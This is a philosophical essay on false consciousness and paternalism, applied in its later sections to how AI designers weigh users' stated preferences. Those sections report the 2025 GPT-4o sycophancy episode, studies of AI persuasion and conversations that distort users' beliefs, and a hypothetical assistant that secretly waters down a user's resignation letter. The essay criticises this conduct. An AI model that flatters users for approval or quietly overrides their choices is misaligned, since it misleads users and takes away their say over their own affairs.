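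The problem is the condition "when nobody is coercing or manipulating them". If people are not yet free of coercion and manipulation, somebody has to predict what they would say if they were, which was Benton's complaint about Lukes. A party could then justify its paternalism again by claiming that the workers would assent if they were free, since only assent that people have actually given can constrain a party or anyone else.

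But people can also reject a true theory because someone has misled them. It would be strange if a theory of propaganda became false whenever the propaganda worked. The solution is to distinguish believing a theory from acting on it.

A critic whose theory the workers have rejected is entitled to keep believing they are mistaken and to keep arguing with them, but not to treat them as if they had accepted it. Habermas came close to this position in 1971, when he wrote that "in a process of enlightenment there can only be participants". He held that only those who would bear the risks of a political struggle can decide to take them, and he criticised Lukács for letting the party's needs determine what was true.

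Free assent also doesn't prove that a belief is true, since people freely accept flattering stories about themselves and damning ones about their enemies. Geuss therefore requires ordinary evidence as well.

### Changing minds without overruling anyone

Paulo Freire, a Brazilian who taught poor adults to read, described a method for this in *Pedagogy of the Oppressed* (1970). He rejected what he called banking education, in which a teacher deposits facts in passive students. His teams showed people pictures of familiar scenes and asked them to talk about what they saw. In Santiago, an educator who wanted to discuss alcoholism showed some tenement residents a picture of a drunk man walking past three young men on a corner. The educator learned something about wages from their response. They said the drunk was the only useful person in the picture, a decent worker like them who was coming home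 from a badly paid job and worrying about his family.

In New York in the late 1960s, feminists held meetings in which each woman answered the same question from her own experience, for instance whether she would rather have a boy or a girl, and why. Women who had blamed themselves for some difficulty often found that the others had it too. Several of these feminists rejected the theory of false consciousness. The Redstockings, a group founded in 1969, declared that women submitted because of "continual, daily pressure from men", not brainwashing.

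The symptom problem can still arise in feminist consciousness-raising groups. Kathie Sarachild's 1968 programme for such groups lists ways in which women resist consciousness, including making excuses for the oppressor and believing that one has found a personal solution. If a woman said that her marriage was happy, the group could treat her answer as one of these forms of resistance. But she was free to leave and not return, so if the group was wrong, she would have lost only an evening.

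The sociologist Peter Berger objected in 1974 that consciousness-raising resembles missionary work, because educated people decide that they understand the world better than the poor do. The objection is partly fair to Freire, who was certain before he met his students that they were oppressed, but less fair to the New York groups, whose members were examining their own lives.

Lukes answers both yes and no to the question of whether persuasion is a kind of power. A persuader causes someone to think what she would not otherwise have thought, but she accepts his reasons for herself, and Lukes sees no way to reconcile the two descriptions. In practice, it may be enough to ask whether she could have said no without losing anything, and whether the same reasons would have convinced her if they had come from someone with no standing.

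The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu doubted that talk could achieve much. He thought that domination shapes bodily habits, such as how people stand, walk and speak, and he criticised feminists for expecting liberation to come from raising consciousness. Lukes replies that this goes far beyond what anyone knows, and that decades of feminism have probably changed how young women use their bodies. If Bourdieu is right about some people, a woman might sincerely conclude that she need not defer to men and still lower her eyes when one speaks. Her words would then be a better guide to what she wants than her conduct, the reverse of what Gramsci expected of workers. Change would also be slow, though it would not follow that force is any faster.

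### Taking preferences at face value

Defenders of the argument sometimes reply that their critics take sides too. Lukes says that when Dahl and his colleagues studied only the decisions that New Haven's politicians made, they were "taking over and reproducing the bias of the system they were studying". An official who cites contented wives as evidence that a custom is fair has likewise taken a side. If the custom produced the contentment, the contentment is not independent evidence of the custom's fairness.

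That is a good reply to anyone who thinks stated preferences are neutral, but it does not show that overruling people is no worse than taking them at their word. If the official wrongly takes a woman at her word, she can usually change her mind later and tell him so, but she has no way to correct him if he wrongly overrules her and puts her protests down to her upbringing. The exceptions are choices that can't be undone. A girl who agrees to marry at thirteen may not get a second chance. Her age and the lasting harm are good reasons to stop the wedding, and they would apply just as well if nobody had shaped her wishes.

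### Using the argument without the licence

A critic can use a false consciousness argument without claiming any right to overrule people if she keeps to these conditions:

- She has evidence of the harm, and of how power shaped the preference, that does not depend on people's refusal to agree with her.
- She says in advance what would show that she is wrong, including things that the people concerned could say or do.
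- She discounts the preference when the powerful cite it as an excuse, and directs any compulsion at them.
- The people whose preference it is can reject her theory without penalty, and keep the final say over their own affairs.

There may still be other grounds for overruling someone, such as an emergency or danger to a third party, but these need a separate defence, which the theory of false consciousness doesn't provide.

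The campaign over infant formula in the 1970s comes close to meeting all four. Companies selling powdered milk in poor countries sent saleswomen dressed as nurses into maternity wards with free samples. Many mothers came to believe that the bottle was the modern and healthy choice. Some had only dirty water to mix with the powder, or diluted it too much because they could not afford enough, and their babies fell ill and died. The companies could say they were giving mothers what they wanted.

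The campaigners could show the harm from medical records, whatever the mothers thought of formula. The mothers wanted healthy babies, so the alleged mistake was about means. Researchers could also test whether marketing made a difference. A review by Donnelly and colleagues in 2000 covered nine randomised trials in North America, in which hospitals gave some new mothers a formula company's gift pack to take home. Fewer of these women breastfed exclusively. The trials show that promotion of this kind can change what mothers do, and they could have shown that it doesn't. They don't show how much the saleswomen in poor countries had achieved.

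In 1981 the World Health Assembly adopted a code that asks governments to stop companies from advertising formula to the public, giving samples to mothers and sending sales staff to see them. Only the United States voted against it. Mothers did not write the code, and some may have been sorry to lose the advertisements, but it restricts the companies and leaves formula on sale. A mother who has no milk, has to go back to work, or prefers the bottle after hearing the campaigners' case can still buy it. If a hospital refused to give her formula because a company had once shaped her wishes, it would be claiming an authority to overrule her choice that the campaigners did not claim.

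## AI designers who discount stated preferences

A company that builds an AI assistant is in a more awkward position than the infant formula campaigners, who had nothing to sell to the mothers they wanted to protect. The company has to decide how far its product should defer to users, even though the product influences what they want and the company earns more if they keep using it.

### Where preferences enter an AI system

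Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude begin as programs that predict text. Developers then train them to give answers that people prefer. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict these choices and then adjust the assistant until its answers score highly.

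To turn choices into scores, developers need a theory of how people choose. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common one, in which the probability that someone picks an option c depends on the utility U she expects from it:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

The number β stands for how reliably people choose what they prefer. If β is 1 and 73 percent of raters pick one answer over another, that answer scores one point higher. A designer who sets β to zero for some group of raters treats their choices as random and so discounts them completely. A negative β would mean people reliably choose what they don't want.

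The designer can't determine the right β from people's choices alone. Tan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that even favouring simpler explanations can't rule out that people are acting against all their preferences. Benton made much the same complaint about real interests in 1981. The observer has to assume something about how well people choose, and that assumption strongly influences the conclusion about what they want.

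People's preferences also affect an AI assistant through the company's written rules for how it should treat their wishes, and through the requests they type. A designer can discount preferences at each point, for example by leaving out some ratings or by training the assistant to give less weight to what a user asks for.

### The flattering model of 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company explained that it had added a training signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It thought this had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Users who tried the update before release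 had seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI had followed the users' reactions and released it, but now promised to hold back future releases over such worries even if users responded well.

OpenAI was surely right to give some stated preferences less weight, but it did not need a theory of false consciousness to justify this, since nobody had to teach users to enjoy praise. Someone who presses thumbs-up under a kind answer has not chosen an assistant that praises everybody's business plan, just as Enoch's Mormon wife had not consented to the set of options she chose from. Many users also complained about the flattery once they noticed it, so OpenAI was partly weighing some of their stated preferences against others.

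### The companies' written rules

Anthropic trains Claude with the help of *Claude's Constitution*, a document about how Claude should behave. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to consider what a user is asking for, the goal behind the request, the user's right to make decisions within their own life, and their long-term wellbeing. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude should voice its concerns and then try to fix it the user's way. It should not make "too many of its own assumptions about what the user 'really' wants", and should ask when a request is ambiguous. The version on Anthropic's website is the final authority on what the company intends Claude to be, though Anthropic admits that Claude's behaviour doesn't always match it.

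Anthropic's rule on dependence comes closest to a theory of real interests. It lets users rely on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection". If someone asks for code and doesn't want to learn programming, there is no harm in Claude just writing it. If she has said that she wants to improve, Claude should take that into account. She has chosen the goal herself, so she can be mistaken only about how to reach it. But Askell and colleagues also allow Claude to infer from other signs that dependence isn't in someone's interest. That user hasn't stated a goal, so Claude's guess about what she would endorse on reflection is what Benton called other-ascription.

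OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that as models become more capable, they need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI takes human agency, one of the five values in the new version, to mean making people better able to understand, choose and act for themselves.

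The blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" puts its own judgment in place of theirs. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that he might regret it. But it should not treat its prediction of what he will eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". Berlin made almost the same objection to officials who coerce people and claim that those people's real selves agreed.

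Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model, or a reader, what to do in hard cases. The angry email does seem easy, since most people have sent one and regretted it. A harder case would be a woman whose husband hits her when he is angry. She asks for help writing him an apology and says the violence was her fault. She may believe that, but she may also be bargaining, in Khader's sense, because she needs him to be calm by this evening. Refusing to write the apology might put her in danger. Under either company's rules, the assistant should probably write it and also tell her that the violence is not her fault and where she can get help.

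These rules cover what an assistant does with a request. They let the company discount users' ratings during training, and may even require it to do so. Anthropic wants Claude not to be sycophantic, so if users rate flattery highly, Anthropic can't simply train Claude on their ratings.

### Arguments for discounting

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel 2020) gave an early version of the argument. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, compares several things an AI system might follow, including a person's instructions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, what she would prefer if she were rational and informed, and her objective interests. He considers revealed preferences a poor guide because people can want things that harm them, can want to control or hurt others, and, as Sen argued, may want less because they have adapted to having few opportunities. A system that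 learned from such preferences would act on data that reflects entrenched discrimination.

Suppose a job-matching service learns from what people click on. In a town where the factories never hired women for skilled work, women click mostly on cleaning jobs, so the service shows them more cleaning jobs. This keeps them in the same kind of work, even though nobody who built the service holds any view about women. Gabriel's argument is a good reason to show them the skilled jobs too, but not to hide the cleaning jobs, which some of them need soon.

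Gabriel is cautious about the remedy. He says designers must apply a "corrective lens or filter" to what they observe to work out what people would want if they were informed, so the method no longer rests on observation alone. Even informed people may want to harm themselves or others. He also asks who has the right to choose the principles an AI system follows. He concludes that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, rather than to identify the true morality and build it in.

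Tan and colleagues object to treating preferences as basic, because people construct them out of reasons and values, and so they shift with the context. They propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as the role of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. We already hold doctors to standards of this kind. A good doctor doesn't prescribe whatever her patients ask for, and medical ethics was not supposed to be the average of their requests. This proposal is more attractive than adjusting the weights of individual preferences, but adaptation could distort a negotiation too, since someone who has learned to expect little will probably ask for little.

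Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that developers should train AI for competence, within limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, even where most people would prefer something else. They point out that developers already do this when they try to reduce flattery. They accept that AI should adapt to local customs and to reasonable disagreements, such as whether to prioritize economic growth or conservation.

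Kazeev and Phan rely partly on the World Values Survey, in which roughly nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said getting a job through connections was extremely widespread or quite common. In Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half said taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. Kazeev and Phan call such preferences "rational adaptations to extractive institutions, not character defects", and argue that an AI which helped people get by in this way would strengthen the institutions that made it necessary.

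The figure of nine in ten doesn't show a preference, though. A man who says jobs go to people with connections may hate that they do. The question about bribes is better evidence, but it doesn't show whether people would keep that view if officials were honest. A mother who pays a clerk to register her child for school is making a bargain, and may well want a country where she wouldn't have to. An assistant could decline to arrange the bribe because bribery is illegal and hurts other people, without any theory about what she really wants.

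Kazeev and Phan's limits also probably would not settle the cases they care about most. They say that commitments like these keep an AI from endorsing caste segregation, but also that views on matters such as gender roles, unlike factual claims, have no external benchmark. An assistant could help a family find a bride of their own caste accurately, honestly, competently and legally, so objecting to that help requires a moral argument about caste.

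Their treatment of lying is much stronger. An AI trained only for good outcomes would probably end up deceiving people, because false confidence helps patients stick to a treatment and runners to their training. Kazeev and Phan call flattery and paternalism mirror images, since both deceive people, the first to win their approval and the second to improve their lives. They would forbid both outright, whatever the lie's benefits, a rule that many vanguards would have broken.

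Advocates of discounting stated preferences answer the charge that it is undemocratic by pointing out that a legitimate process can still produce bad norms. That is true, but being right about norms doesn't give someone the authority to impose them, just as an accountant who is right about her client's money has no authority to decide how he spends it. The advocates also propose that developers publish the limits with reasons and let affected communities challenge them, which does more to answer Estlund's question of what makes the expert boss.

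### The case for taking people at their word

OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it doesn't want control of AI concentrated in the hands of a few, and that it wants more people to help shape AI. A company that decides whose wishes count is one of those few. This is the most general reason for designers to take people at their word, and it applies even to designers with excellent judgment.

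There is also a practical reason to respect stated preferences, which is that an assistant usually knows very little about the person using it. Suppose a tenant asks for help with a humble letter to her landlord about a broken boiler. An assistant that took her for a victim of lifelong deference might write a list of demands instead. But she is two months behind on the rent, which she didn't mention, and he could evict her. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them", and in a case like this that presumption is more likely to be correct.

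A designer's mistakes also affect more people. A friend who misjudges the tenant spoils one letter, but a company that trains its assistant to read humility as oppression will spoil the letters of everyone in her position. They may never find out that others had the same trouble, and the company won't find out either if it takes their complaints as further signs of deference.

Kazeev and Phan reply that nobody takes everyone at their word. A company that says it follows aggregate preferences follows the preferences of the people it paid for ratings. The people who press the buttons in an app are also a selected group. This is right, and it means that designers who do nothing have still made a choice. But if the raters are unrepresentative, the obvious remedy is to ask more people. A skewed sample doesn't show that the people already asked were wrong.

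A designer has more freedom to discount users' ratings than their requests. The tenant's letter is her own affair, and she has a strong claim to the final say over it. But if she gives an answer a thumbs-up and the company trains on her rating, it affects the answers that strangers get, and she has no special authority over those. If she had approved an answer that falsely told her she could stop paying rent until the boiler worked, the company would have good reason to ignore her rating to protect other tenants. Similarly, OpenAI could stop training on approval of flattery and still let its models write a compliment for anyone who asked.

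### Shaping wants and then judging them

AI designers who discount stated preferences differ from most critics of ideology because their companies help shape the preferences they later have to assess. Marcuse, for example, had no role in making the cars he thought people should stop wanting.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, set this out formally. Let x be the state of the world, θ a person's preferences and b their beliefs. Let a be what the AI does, and m the way the product presents information and options. Then the next state of all three (marked with a prime) depends on everything in the present one:

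(x′, θ′, b′) ~ P( · | x, θ, b, a, m)

In the usual approach, θ stays fixed and the AI tries to satisfy it. Here θ changes, partly because of a and m. Training determines a, while designers and institutions choose m directly. An AI could therefore score well by satisfying people's preferences or by changing them to match what it provides.

Kanwal and Tran would limit this influence with several constraints. One is that people should still endorse how things went when they look back with their final preferences. By itself this would be a weak safeguard, because the AI has helped to produce those preferences, much as the health officer who also runs the village school has helped to produce the villagers' gratitude. Kanwal and Tran also require that people's beliefs stay well grounded and that the AI doesn't manipulate them. The designer will normally still have to decide how much influence is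 too much.

A stricter rule from Micah Carroll and colleagues lets an AI act only in ways that are at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. Doing nothing always passes this test, so an AI following the rule would probably often do nothing.

Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment in which Facebook altered what 689,003 people saw in their feeds and changed the emotions they expressed. The effect was small, as users who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand. A randomised study before the 2018 American election is more useful because it measured the effect of removing an influence. People who gave up Facebook followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being.

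The best evidence about assistants comes from one of the companies that make them. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used automated methods to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgments that weren't their own, or acting against their own values. They found severe potential for false beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, for distorted value judgments in about one in 2,100, and for actions against users' own values in about one in 6,000. In some conversations, Claude told users that a partner was abusive, or wrote messages about their relationships that the users seem to have sent word for word.

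Users rated the conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average. Where there were signs that users had acted on Claude's judgments or scripts, ratings fell below average, and some users expressed regret. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave high ratings.

These rates are low, though a million conversations would include about 770 with severe potential for false beliefs. Most of the figures concern potential harm, and a transcript can't show what happened to the user afterwards. Users also weren't passive, and often asked Claude to tell them what to do. Still, the ratings matter most for a designer, because a company that trained on approval would reward some conversations that leave people worse informed, and those people might never complain.

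Experiments show that an AI model's persuasiveness depends heavily on its designer's choices. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 language models about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and instructing it how to argue increased it by up to 27 percent. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered much less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. About two-fifths of the persuasive effect remained a month later. In a 2025 *Nature* study by Hause Lin and colleagues, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, while effects on opinions of candidates in Canada and Poland were larger, at around ten points.

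The participants were in a study, whereas people at home can close the window. The experiments show that a company could train its assistant to change people's politics to some extent, but not that any company has. They also show that doing so would be a choice, because the effect depends heavily on how the company trains and instructs the model.

Rosalie Waelen's *Why AI Ethics Is a Critical Theory* (2022) argues that most concerns in AI ethics are fundamentally about power and emancipation, as in the tradition of Marcuse and Habermas. Gramsci's theory of intellectuals also fits AI companies quite well. The people who write an assistant's rules organise and instruct others for a living, and like the clergy and scholars Gramsci described, they may consider themselves independent of the people in charge. A historian would want to know what the assistant tells people about subjects in which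 the company has an interest. If assistants taught users that AI companies need little regulation, the companies could not fairly cite that belief in their own defence, just as the fathers in Aytac and Rossi's example could not fairly cite their children's belief that father knows best after teaching it to them.

### A poll with weights

Suppose a company polls a thousand people on which of two answers its assistant should give to a certain question. All 600 members of a subordinate group favour answer A, and the other 400 people favour B. The designer believes that the group's upbringing has distorted its preferences, and counts each of its votes at a weight w between 0 and 1. Answer A then gets 600w votes against B's 400, so B wins if w is below two thirds.

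| Weight of each of the 600 votes | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | A |
| 0.7 | 420 | 400 | A |
| 0.65 | 390 | 400 | B |
| 0.5 | 300 | 400 | B |

The designer could not learn from any study of people's upbringing whether the right weight is 0.7 or 0.65. But if the assistant always gives the answer with the higher total, that difference changes what all thousand people hear. A designer who knows the votes before setting the weight has in effect picked the winner. Setting the weight before knowing the votes still puts the group at a disadvantage. At a weight of one half, the group would have to outnumber everyone else by more than two to one to get its way.

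Lukes' relevant counterfactual suggests that the designer should instead ask how many of the 600 would have favoured B if nobody had had power over them. If that number is k, A gets 600 − k and B gets 400 + k, so B wins only if k is more than 100. The designer therefore needs evidence that more than a sixth of the 600 would have chosen differently. Such evidence could come, for instance, from similar people who grew up elsewhere. It could also show that k is 30, in which case A should win despite the distortion. A weight of 0.65 gives the designer the result he wants without any estimate of k.

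Even good evidence about k would not identify the people whose votes the power had changed. A better approach would be to tell all thousand people what the designer thinks the group has been prevented from learning, and then poll them again. If the 600 still favour A, the designer may still believe they are mistaken, but can no longer attribute their preference to not having been told.

### Testing the designer

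Designers have to pass the same tests as critics of ideology, and in some ways they can do so more easily. Lukes had to rely on a comparison of Gary and East Chicago, but a company can randomly give some users a less flattering assistant for three months and see whether they come to prefer it. It can also compare new users with people who have used the product for years, or ask people what they think of it after a month without it. If users who have used both versions choose the less flattering one, that is good evidence that their earlier approval of flattery was a poor guide to what they wanted. The company ought to publish the result whichever version they choose.

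Designers can also check the mechanism. OpenAI identified a specific training signal that had probably made its model more flattering, which is more than most theorists of ideology have done for anything they criticised. But outsiders can't easily do the same, because the company holds the ratings and the conversations. The company is also judging its own case. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) openly listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. Askell and colleagues likewise write that Claude is central to Anthropic's commercial success. Those interests could lead a company to keep people hooked, or to override their wishes whenever those wishes might embarrass it.

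Designers do worst at securing free assent. A user can argue with an assistant, ignore its advice or cancel a subscription. But someone whose ratings a company has discounted in training usually doesn't know it, so she can't accept or reject the reason. Publishing the rules helps, because people can read them and object, as Mowshowitz did. But most users won't read such a long document, and continuing to use the product doesn't mean they agree with the rules. OpenAI tells its models not to treat a predicted decision as one the user has made. Similarly, a company that predicts its users would approve of how it weights their ratings, if they thought about it, shouldn't treat that prediction as their approval.

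### Telling the user or reweighting in silence

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to write her resignation letter because her brother's family expects her to look after their father. The assistant could write the letter and mention that her employer may have to offer her unpaid leave. That gives her a fact she can check and use as she likes. It could also ask, before writing, whether she wants to leave or feels that she has no choice. The question puts slightly more pressure on her, but she can answer it briefly and still get her letter.

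Or the designers could have trained the assistant to protect women from family pressure. It writes a resignation letter so vague that her manager takes it for a request for leave, and when she later searches for care arrangements, it lists nursing homes first. She may even be better off. But she believes that she has resigned, and nobody has given her a chance to say that she is tired of the job, or that her father once did the same for her. If she is unhappy with the outcome, she will blame her manager or herself.

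Asking questions can also become a way of overruling people. An assistant that asked her to reconsider every time she mentioned her father would wear her down, and it could keep asking longer than any relative could. Askell and colleagues note that people generally find moralising disrespectful. Asking her once and then doing what she says avoids most of this problem.

A company can't ask every user about every rating, so in training it is harder to avoid discounting some ratings without raising it with the user. The company can still publish which kinds of approval it discounts and its evidence for doing so, and let users choose where the choice affects only them. Someone who has read that the company trains against flattery but still wants a warmer assistant could then turn up the warmth in the settings.
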